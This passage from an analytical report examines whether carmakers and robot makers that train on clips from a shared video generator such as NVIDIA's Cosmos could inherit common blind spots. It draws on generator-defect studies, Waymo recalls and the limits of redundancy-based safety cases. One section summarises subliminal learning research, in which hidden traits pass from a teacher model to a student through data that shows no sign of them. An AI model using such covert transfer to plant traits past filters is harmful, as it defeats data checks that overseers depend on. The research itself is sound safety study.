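In one experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict a car's path and added generated clips of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. These clips made up at most 2% of the training data. The model's error fell by 11% in scenes with vulnerable road users and by 7% in left turns, while its overall error rose by 0.3%. Anyone looking only at the overall error would have missed these improvements, and could just as easily miss harm of the same size.

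An average can also rise while one category gets worse. When Ren and colleagues added generated lidar scans to 1,000 real clips, a detector's average score rose from 0.240 to 0.250 because it became better at finding buses and trucks. Its score for cars fell from 0.371 to 0.366, with a similar small drop when they used 2,000 real clips. More generated data did not always help. On Waymo's public driving dataset, one camera-based vehicle detection score rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one Cosmos clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers.

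These results do not show that Cosmos caused a blind spot, but the tests were too small to detect a rare one. A type of scene that makes up one in 1,000 clips would appear about three times in the 2,800 test clips. Failing on all three would lower the score by about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the gain of more than 3 points from adding Cosmos clips.

Testing on generated clips would be worse still. In an extreme case from *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier performed badly on real images, but a developer who compared models using only generated images could not have noticed this.

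### Robots that learn tasks from generated video

Robot developers sometimes rely on generated video much more heavily, because they want robots to learn tasks that nobody has demonstrated. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator on recordings of people controlling a robot remotely. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the task. Another model estimated the movements that would produce each video, and they trained the robot's control model on the videos paired with these estimates.

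Most of these experiments used Wan 2.1, which is from the same family as the model that Cosmos 3's video encoder came from. Adding generated demonstrations to the real ones, which numbered 10 to 13 for most tasks, raised a humanoid robot's average success rate over four tasks from 37% to 46.4%. Two types of robot arm also improved, from 23% to 37% and from 21% to 45.5%.

The humanoid had no real demonstrations of 14 new tasks. People had shown it only how to pick things up and put them down, and it averaged 11.2% on the new tasks. After training on 50 generated videos of each task, it averaged 43.2%, with scores ranging from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. Some tasks may be harder than others, or the generator may depict them less well. A second company using the same generator for the same tasks would also have no real demonstrations to correct the generator's errors.

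Jang and colleagues also compared generators on how well their videos followed instructions and the laws of physics. Robots trained on videos from higher-scoring generators performed better. The generator's quality therefore affects the downstream model, at least on average, and its weaknesses probably carry over as well as its strengths.

### Defects in current generators

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in five video generators: two versions of Cosmos (Predict2 and Predict2.5), Google's Veo 3.1, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2. It compared generated robot videos with real recordings that began from the same image. In some videos the robot performed the wrong action. In others, objects appeared from nowhere, vanished, drifted out of position or jumped between frames.

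How often objects wrongly appeared or vanished was the best measure for telling good generators from bad ones. The generators made 0.11 to 0.21 such errors per frame on recordings of a humanoid robot, and 0.26 to 0.34, or about one every three or four frames, on recordings of a two-armed robot in kitchens. These rates are probably less reliable than the comparisons between generators, because a single AI model located the objects and its mistakes affect the counts. A robot that completes a task by a different route from the recording can also be counted as an error.

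Predict2 had the best overall score for such errors on the humanoid recordings and the worst on the kitchen recordings, while HunyuanVideo rose from third to first. A generator's defects therefore depend heavily on the scene, so a company can't assume that a generator that works well for one robot will work well for another.

An update can also bring new defects. With the same settings on the humanoid recordings, Predict2.5 made objects appear from nowhere 52% more often than Predict2, although it kept objects in more stable positions. Much of the deterioration was in clips that Predict2 had handled cleanly. If several companies upgraded at once, they could all acquire this weakness.

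These differences suggest that some defects come from the model rather than from chance. But average error rates don't show whether a particular defect recurs. Testing that would require generating the same scene many times from different random noise and checking whether the same object vanishes each time.

### Evidence that models inherit defects, and evidence against

Training on flawed generated clips can make a driving model worse. In *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) generated driving clips from written prompts with Veo 3, Sora and Pika, much as Company A does. Some clips contained errors such as melting cars, contradictory lane markings and a cyclist whose bicycle kept disappearing. An object detector trained only on real images scored 42.0 on KITTI, a collection of real driving images. Adding unfiltered generated clips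 to the training data lowered the score to 39.4. Adding the same number of frames from filtered clips instead raised it to 44.5, so the difference came from the quality of the clips.

Khose and colleagues found a matching result for the two versions of Cosmos. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, a control model based on Predict2 succeeded 95.45% of the time, compared with 86.70% for one based on Predict2.5, which invents more objects. The comparison covers only one pair of generators, and Khose and colleagues appear to have adapted the generators themselves to predict actions. If so, the result is better evidence about control models built on Cosmos than about models that only learn from its clips.

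NVIDIA tested something similar one stage earlier, when it trained the generator itself on simulated video. According to *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA fine-tuned the Nano version on each of its five simulated collections separately and then on all five together. Fine-tuning on three of the collections, including the one for driving, lowered the score for driving videos by 0.38 to 1.42 points out of 100, but fine-tuning on all five together raised it by 0.33. The score for videos of people fell by 0.38 to 0.69 points in all six versions. NVIDIA says this is because simulators don't yet reproduce how real people look, move and behave.

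Mixing sources therefore seems to have removed a weakness that only some of them had, but not one they all shared. If the same is true of generated clips, a company that buys from several generators will avoid a gap in Cosmos only if the other generators don't have it. The evidence is thin because the changes are small and all six versions were measured against the same original score. If that score was unusually high for videos of people, all six would appear to get worse.

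The best evidence against inheritance comes from language models. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often take the shortcut of answering "yes" if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 to generate training examples, then trained a second copy on them. They expected the second copy to improve on ordinary questions but do worse on questions designed to defeat the shortcut.

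They repeated the experiment with six starting models, trained on anywhere from zero to about 392,000 real examples. The expected pattern appeared clearly for only one. Among examples with the answer "yes", 3.9% of the generated ones had complete word overlap, compared with 1.6% of the real ones. But overlap also became more common in examples with other answers, so it predicted "yes" only slightly better than it did in the real examples.

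In most settings, though, adding real examples helped more with the difficult questions, or did less harm, than adding generated ones. When Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples in which the shortcut always worked, the model's accuracy on questions where word overlap was misleading fell towards zero. A strong bias can therefore pass to the downstream model if nothing in the training data contradicts it. A generator that always showed overturned lorries with their wheels towards the camera might create such a bias, while one that never showed overturned lorries would mainly leave the model no better at handling them.

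### How far automatic filters help

Xiang and colleagues' filter kept roughly half of the clips. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings, yet it turned harmful training data into useful data. A mediocre filter can therefore improve the average quality of the data and still miss the same kind of defect every time.

Khose and colleagues asked several vision-language models, which interpret images or video and answer in text, whether the robot in each of 468 clips had completed its task. The best single model, Kimi-K2.5, matched human judgments 74.4% of the time and had an F1 score of 69.5%. If its errors were evenly divided between accepting failures and rejecting successes, using it to filter the clips would reduce the share showing failed tasks from 58% to about 30%.

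Combining judges did not cancel their errors. Some accepted too many clips and others rejected too many, so the outcome of a vote can depend on which judges take part. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

Suppose companies A and B each generate 1,000 clips in which a lorry's trailer melts into the road, and both use a filter that misses this defect 90% of the time. Each company keeps about 900 of the bad clips. The clips are different, but both models learn the same error from them. A filter with different weaknesses might remove most of B's bad clips.

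A shared filter can also remove events that the generator does produce. Xiang and colleagues class cars sliding sideways and pedestrians walking in the middle of the road as unrealistic behaviour. Both happen on real roads, and they are among the dangerous events that companies want to generate. If a filter rejects clips for unusual behaviour, every company that uses it could lose the same rare events.

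The filter in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* checks for visual errors, such as distorted shapes and disappearing objects, and ignores minor imperfections. It discarded only 3% of the clips, which could mean that the clips were good or that the filter was lenient.

### Shared starting weights and subliminal learning

Filters can remove only defects that are detectable in the clips. Research on subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass between models through data that shows no sign of them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" language model a preference for a particular animal. The teacher then generated data with no reference to the animal, such as number sequences. A "student" model trained on this data acquired the preference, but the researchers did not find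 this transfer between models with different starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) explains why shared starting weights would matter. Let Δθ be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired the preference, and δθ the change in the student's weights when it trains on the teacher's output. If both models started from the same weights and δθ · Δθ is positive, a small enough change moves the student closer to the teacher. The student can then acquire traits of the teacher besides the skill in the training data.

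Hatami and colleagues tested this with models that interpret images. The teacher counted geometric shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept only valid answers, so a correctness filter would not have removed any of them. Students trained on these answers still chose the animal the teacher was biased towards up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher.

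Such traits can also affect generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student model was trained on number sequences written by a teacher model that had been instructed to love cats. When the student was used to interpret prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, cats appeared more often than with the original model. Preferences for colours and art styles did not carry over to the images in the same way.

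Shared starting weights make a large difference, though they are not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparison student did. Among small Pythia language models, 97% of students met this test when they started from the same model as the teacher, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and training order differed, 19% met it, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. When the teacher and student came from different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

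Researchers disagree about whether the training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that subliminal learning occurs only with low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. Low-rank training is relevant to robots because Jang and colleagues used it to adapt their video generators.

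A carmaker that trains its own perception model on Cosmos clips resembles the cases with weak transfer. A robot maker that builds its control model on Cosmos and also trains it on Cosmos clips is closer to the cases with strong transfer. That control model would already have any gap in the original Cosmos because it inherits the weights, so subliminal learning would add only traits that the generator acquired later, for instance if several robot makers used clips from the same post-trained version. These experiments tested preferences that researchers had deliberately given the teacher, not whether a blind spot can pass through generated video.

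### What keeps a defect common and what breaks it up

Companies are most likely to end up with the same defects when they download the same ready-made dataset, because they get the same errors in the same scenes. NVIDIA has released 81,802 generated clips from *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, based on 5,843 recordings. Two segments of each recording in seven conditions would give exactly that number, so apparently the release includes every combination and no filter removed any.

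Companies that generate their own clips from the same released weights get different clips, but the clips probably have similar tendencies. Default settings can make the clips more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that choices programmers left to the AI converged on common defaults, while choices they made themselves stayed varied. In competitions with more similar entries, scores also dropped more when scoring moved from public to hidden test data. If A, B and C all accept the seven standard conditions in NVIDIA's driving pipeline, none will get smoke, hail or a sandstorm unless it writes its own prompt.

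In a pipeline like NVIDIA's, a company's own driving logs supply the scene layouts for generated video as well as real examples. Companies with different logs therefore get different events, even if Cosmos renders rain the same way for all of them. NVIDIA's tools also let developers design new camera paths through a recorded scene.

Post-training can change the generator's errors. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of Cosmos for the Waymo dataset to reduce the mismatch with NVIDIA's recordings. How much post-training helps probably depends on how far it changes the model. Jang and colleagues chose low-rank training because it helps a generator keep what it learned from internet video, but it may also preserve the gaps in what the generator learned.

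Combining different sensors offers some protection. A lidar can detect a large object across the road even if a camera model doesn't recognise it as a lorry. But Cosmos can also generate lidar scans, either from the scene layout or from camera images. If a company generates lidar scans from faulty synthetic images, the same error can affect the training data for both sensors.

### The missing experiment

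No experiment appears to have tested a shared generator directly. Researchers could do so with four independent teams and four generators that share as few parts as possible. Each team would use its own network design and real recordings. It would train four models, each with clips from a different generator, and a fifth with the same amount of training but no generated clips. Researchers would then test all twenty models on the same real scenes.

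| Pairs of models from different teams | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same generator | 24 |
| Different generators | 72 |
| No generator | 6 |

The main result would be the excess co-failure for each kind of pair. If it were higher for pairs with the same generator than for pairs with different generators, sharing would be the likely cause, because both groups contain the same sixteen models. The pairs with no generator would show how often the teams' models fail together without generated clips, and so whether the clips increase or reduce joint failures. The researchers should also report the co-failure rate itself.

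None of the test scenes should have been in a generator's training data. A random sample would contain too few rare events, so the researchers would need to collect extra examples and give them less weight when calculating overall rates. If two models trained on video from the same generator fail together on 40% of scenes with overturned lorries, and two trained on video from different generators fail together on 25%, about 150 such scenes would usually be enough to detect the difference. More scenes would not make up for having only four generators, which might not be typical of others.

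The teams could repeat the experiment with a common filter and default prompts to see how much these add to shared failures. They could also test control models that start from a generator's weights, or include a generator whose training data lacks one kind of event.

Ren and colleagues measured clear gains with only 2,000 real clips, so training the models may be easier than finding 150 real recordings of overturned lorries.

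## What incidents in driverless fleets show

Robotaxis already meet rare scenes on public roads, and US regulators publish records of some incidents. No regulator or company has publicly traced an incident to a generator that several companies share. But the records include common-mode failures within single fleets, where the cars run the same software, and a few cases in which cars from different companies failed in similar ways.

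### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes only this event. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

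Waymo restricted all of these cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This made the situation rarer but did not change how the software responds to a flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. If an overturned lorry exposed a fault in Company A's software, A could protect its own fleet just as quickly. But A's recall would not cover cars from B and C, and few people would think to check those cars unless they knew that all three companies used the same generator.

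Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes are a better example of how fast a failure can repeat. The table combines the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two accounts of a second recall, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | Response |
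|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Reviewed with the next five |
| 19 April | 5 | Temporary limits on freeway driving, then operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | New limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and new software by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California freeway ban, nationwide pause, and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on three days. Several cars from one fleet can reach the same closure within hours, and cars with the same software tend to respond in the same way. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo doesn't say how many of its cars handled these closures correctly, so outsiders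 can't calculate how often the software fails at a closure.

A fleet with common software can also be repaired quickly. Waymo updated all its driverless vehicles within two weeks in June, but the problem returned in the autumn. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

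The date of the last three entries matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, while accounts of the recall filing give 9 November. The later date fits KQED's report of 17 November, which placed them in the previous week. Even if they happened on 9 November, the three cars may not have received the update, since the June repair took two weeks to reach the whole fleet.

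A software release can also give every car a new fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo blames software released from 20 August 2025 onwards for cars driving past stopped school buses, and treats its 5 November release as having fixed the problem. But according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy failed.

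In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman counts the buses, the floods and the spring construction zones as three cases in which incidents continued after a quick fix. A new version of a shared generator could likewise reach every company that uses it without closing the gap.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop more than once, so the authority's figure may overstate the number of cars.

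People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the problem was not simply an inability to handle dark signals. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars performed well at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the power cut continued into the evening, more cars sent requests, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo suspended its service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide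 update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively.

Eckhardt and Lee's model does not cover this kind of failure, because one program's failure in the model never makes the situation harder for the next. In San Francisco, the cars relied on the same remote staff, so each request lengthened the queue for the other cars, and some failures helped cause others. A shared generator would not link cars from A, B and C in this way, so the number of stalled Waymos is a poor guide to how many cars a shared blind spot would affect. Both risks can be triggered by an event that affects every company's cars at once, such as a citywide power cut or an ice storm.

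### Similar failures at different companies

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Eight months later, a Waymo robotaxi hit a metal barrier while turning and also tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles.

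Aleksandar Bauranov compares the two incidents in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, to argue that companies should have to learn from one another's failures. He writes that NHTSA's incident database contains other cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

Clips from Cosmos can't have caused either incident, because both happened before Cosmos launched in January 2025. Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is often sensible, and both companies had apparently designed their cars to do so. This becomes dangerous when a car can't tell that a person or object is caught on it. The incidents may be similar simply because two teams overlooked this danger separately, just as more than one of Knight and Leveson's students forgot the same angle.

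Other clear examples are hard to find in the US records. Bauranov lists two more recurring problems, but neither is good evidence that different companies' software fails alike. Passengers have repeatedly opened robotaxi doors into oncoming traffic, but this depends partly on the passengers. Cars passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year, but all of them were Waymos. Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States, so when a behaviour recurs in the database, the most likely explanation is that one company's software has failed again.

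Even many similar failures would not point to shared training data, because all the companies have to solve the same driving tasks under much the same traffic laws. Any company whose cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and ask for help when in doubt could have had Waymo's backlog of requests during the power cut. Similar sensors and network designs can also produce similar errors, as the overlap between YOLO detectors suggests.

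Stronger evidence would be an unusual failure that occurs mainly in the cars of companies that use the same generator. Suppose cars from companies A, B and C, which share a generator, recognised overturned lorries with their wheels towards the camera but missed those facing the other way, while cars trained with other generators recognised both. If the fault had also appeared soon after each company retrained its software on clips from a new version of the generator, there would be good reason to suspect the generator. To check, one of the companies could retrain the software without those clips and test it on a reconstruction of the crash.

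### Why the absence of a traced incident proves little

Crash reports are very unlikely to reveal where a company got its training data. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current US reporting rules for certain crashes in which a driverless or partly automated system was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA says that, with three exceptions, the report form collects the kind of information that is widely available from police and public crash databases, but police don't normally know how a company trained its software.

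The exceptions are the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep all three confidential. A company could mention a generator in the narrative, but Tesla's narratives in the public database are redacted, according to Bauranov. A version number would not identify the generator either, although the data NHTSA published under its 2023 order had separate fields for hardware and software versions.

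The recall form has fields for the cause of a defect and the supplier of the faulty component. Waymo left both blank in its reports on floods, construction zones and school buses. Even a company that filled them in might not mention the world model that generated its training clips, because the clips are not a component of the car.

The reporting order also excludes failures that don't end in a crash, such as last autumn's freeway entries or a car stalling at a dark junction. Three city agencies, SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department, objected when California let Waymo start commercial driverless service in the city without requiring it to report street obstructions by its cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic during the power cut.

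Some reports that companies do file are incomplete or wrong. Cruise's crash report didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA also warns that companies have sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and vice versa.

Another change in crash reporting may make shared suppliers harder to spot. When a carmaker and its software developer are both responsible for a vehicle, only one of them now has to report a crash, unless the other has materially different information. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But they could have helped an outsider notice that two brands used the same developer's software.

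Even complete and accurate crash reports might not yet include a failure caused by a shared world model, because the order covers only crashes on US roads, and the companies that use Cosmos account for little of the driverless traffic there. Waymo has its own generator, and several of the driving companies linked to Cosmos, such as Li Auto and TIER IV, are based outside the United States.

A rough calculation shows that a deadly flaw could go unnoticed in a small fleet. Bauranov estimates that robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles. If Waymo's competitors' share of those miles matches their share of rides, they have driven at most about 10 million miles combined. If they all had a blind spot that killed one person every 10 million miles on average, about nine times the average death rate on US roads, there would still be a 37% chance that it had not killed anyone yet. A single death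 would not reveal a pattern across companies.

Incident records are even less complete for robots. NHTSA's order applies only to motor vehicles on public roads, and robots in warehouses, factories or homes appear to have no comparable reporting system. If robots from three manufacturers all dropped the same kind of package, each manufacturer might treat the problem as its own and fix it privately. Yet there is better evidence that companies train on Cosmos clips in robotics than in driving, so robots are more likely than driverless vehicles to share a gap in Cosmos, even though their failures are less likely to become public.

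## What shared blind spots do to fleet safety arguments

Companies and regulators can't yet tell from incident records whether companies share a blind spot, so they have to judge a fleet's safety from other evidence. They often present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These arguments tend to assume that systems fail independently, which lets a small amount of testing support a strong safety claim. If two systems learned from the same generator, that assumption may be false.

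One objection is that cars from rival companies don't normally act as backups for each other, so a shared blind spot doesn't change the expected number of crashes. A regulator who cares only about that number should want each company to use whatever training data makes its own cars safest, regardless of how much it overlaps with other companies' data.

This is correct for most crashes on most days, but wrong where one system backs up another. The clearest example is inside a single car.

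### Two sensing channels in one car

Many driverless cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and their engineers count on one sensor to detect what another misses. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW used this reasoning in the safety argument for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In one simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice.

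Allowing for the uncertainty in such small counts, the estimated miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so assuming independence cuts the required testing a hundredfold.

A shared gap in the training data could eliminate much of that benefit. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is with a person lying in the road, and the generator never produces such a scene. If the camera and lidar models both learned from its output and both miss the person every time, the system fails about 11 times in 100,000 encounters, ten times the estimate. The test probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is a 90% chance that none of its 1,000 encounters includes a person lying in the road.

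Werling and colleagues model conditions that affect several parts of the car at once, instead of taking independence for granted. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. They advise engineers to include even a weak influence if it affects more than one redundant channel. A common generator is such an influence. It is harder to study than rain because engineers can compare wet and dry runs on a test track, but have no equivalent test for a gap in the training data that nobody has identified.

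### How much testing redundancy saves

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much testing a second channel saves and how quickly that saving disappears. It starts from the death rate on German roads in 2019, which was one per 250 million kilometres. At one labelled camera image every ten metres, that is 25 billion images per death. To be 95% confident of a failure rate, testers need to cover about three times the average distance between failures without a failure. Requiring the car to be ten times safer than a human driver, and allowing perception errors to account for only half of the remaining risk, brings the total to 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about a third of Germany's annual GDP.

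These are the study's most favourable assumptions. The study then divides the perception system into channels, each of which can detect other road users by itself, so the system fails only if every channel fails.

| Perception system | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Tested as a whole | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion |
| Two independent channels | 52.2 million |
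| Three independent channels | 1.54 million |

Two independent channels reduce the data required by a factor of about 28,700, but a correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises that reduced requirement about 700-fold. At that correlation, the second channel fails roughly 1% of the time when the first one does, so adding it makes the system only about a hundred times more reliable, however good the two channels are.

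Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between the errors of paired small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate halves of the collection. Changing the network's design or starting weights barely changed the correlation, though the two designs were very similar. At a correlation of 0.6, a second channel would cut failures by less than half, and the extra work of testing each channel on its own data would cancel the saving.

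Giving the networks different views helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average correlation was about 0.25, although they were also less accurate. Training two networks to make different mistakes brought their correlation below 0.3 but cut their average accuracy on the letters from 91% to 72%.

The study used handwritten letters, so it can't show how strongly a real camera's errors correlate with a radar's. Its more general result is that showing two channels' correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. A company therefore can't reduce its testing by first using tests to prove that the channels are independent. It has to justify the assumption of independence by explaining how it built the channels, including where it got their training data.

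### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has the most developed argument for independence. According to its *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and it combines both systems in the finished product. Each system builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye multiplies their miss rates to get the chance that both miss an object. It estimates that each system needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data before modeling the surroundings.

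The mathematical version, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), allows failures to be correlated, but assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. Three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each has at most a probability p of missing a danger, and at most p of reporting one that isn't there, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². For a target of one dangerous mistake in a billion, this reduces the test data needed from about a billion examples to about 100,000.

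The argument still works with a fairly large c, as long as c stays fixed. With a c of 250, each subsystem would have to be about 16 times as reliable and would need about 16 times as much test data, but the total would still be far below a billion examples. But c can rise as the subsystems improve, because ordinary testing removes the separate failures first. If two subsystems each failed once in 100,000 examples, and a tenth of those failures came from a shared blind spot where both always fail, c would be about 10,000. The two would fail together a thousand times as often as the target allows.

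The best reason to expect a low c is that different sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it and lidar tends to detect objects that don't exist. In Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares combining such sensors to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

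The comparison with two phones is a good one for faults that begin in the phones, but both phones lose their signal if they depend on the same mast and it fails. Similarly, different sensors protect a car from faults that begin in the sensors. If the camera and lidar models both learned from scenes in which no lorry ever lies on its side, both could miss one that does, and the physical differences between the sensors might not help. Cosmos can generate both camera and lidar data, so a company could create this dependence unintentionally. There is no evidence that Mobileye has done so. A company that wanted to rely on Mobileye's reasoning could train one channel only on recorded data.

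It could also add a channel that doesn't learn from data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a design in which several AI perception models vote, with a separate fallback that uses no AI. Generated training clips can't directly affect this fallback, but engineers could still give it a blind spot by tuning it on generated scenes.

### One hazard, several fleets

Correlated failures across companies matter most when one event exposes many cars at once. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains why road testing can't rule out such an event. In 2016, American drivers travelled about 85 million miles per death. To be 95% sure of matching that figure, a company would have to test for 255 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to 403 million miles, and a second would raise it to 535 million.

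This calculation assumes that failures are random and independent. Koopman and colleagues reject that assumption because cars with the same software have the same defects, and the events that trigger those defects often affect many cars at once. Their examples include blizzards, wildfires, the change to summer time and unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween.

They compare the result to a zero-day attack in computer security, in which attackers exploit a flaw before anyone has repaired it. A company may accept some undiscovered defects because it expects the first crash from each defect to reveal it in time to prevent most further crashes. If the trigger reaches hundreds of cars on the same evening, the company has no time to react.

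Koopman and colleagues had a single fleet in mind, but a shared generator could extend the problem to several. An ice storm might overturn lorries across a region where companies A, B and C all operate. If only A's cars have a blind spot for overturned lorries, some of them will come up behind one of B's cars that has already stopped, which they will recognise. If all three companies' cars have the blind spot, none will stop in time to protect the cars behind. Sharing a blind spot removes the slight protection that rival companies' cars give each other, so it could increase the expected number of crashes as well as cluster them. Ten crashes in one evening can also do more harm than ten spread over a year, because a city has a limited number of ambulances.

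### Suspended services and insured losses

When a regulator suspends one robotaxi company, as California did with Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, passengers can normally switch to another. They might not be able to if the regulator traced a crash to a gap in a generator that several companies use. The regulator would have good reason to suspend all of those companies until each showed that its own cars were safe, even if some had already filled the gap with their own recordings. A city that relied on robotaxis could then lose all of them at once.

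Waymo currently provides nearly all robotaxi rides in the United States, so a failure shared across developers would take away few alternatives there. Relying on one operator is a more immediate problem in that market than sharing a world foundation model.

Insurers face a similar problem. Li and colleagues name self-driving cars as a field where different companies may build models on similar data. In the earlier example of five companies, each generator has a 10% chance of a gap that causes ten extra crashes a year at every company using it. To be 99% sure it has enough money, an insurer covering all five must be able to pay for 20 extra crashes a year if the companies use five unrelated generators, and 50 if they share one.

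Holding extra money in reserve makes insurance more expensive. An insurer could reduce the risk by covering companies that use different generators, but only if it knew which generator each company used.

### One company's record as evidence about another

Few companies have anything close to 255 million test miles, so a company may also cite a competitor's clean record as evidence that the technology is safe. How much that record adds depends on whether the companies faced different hazards.

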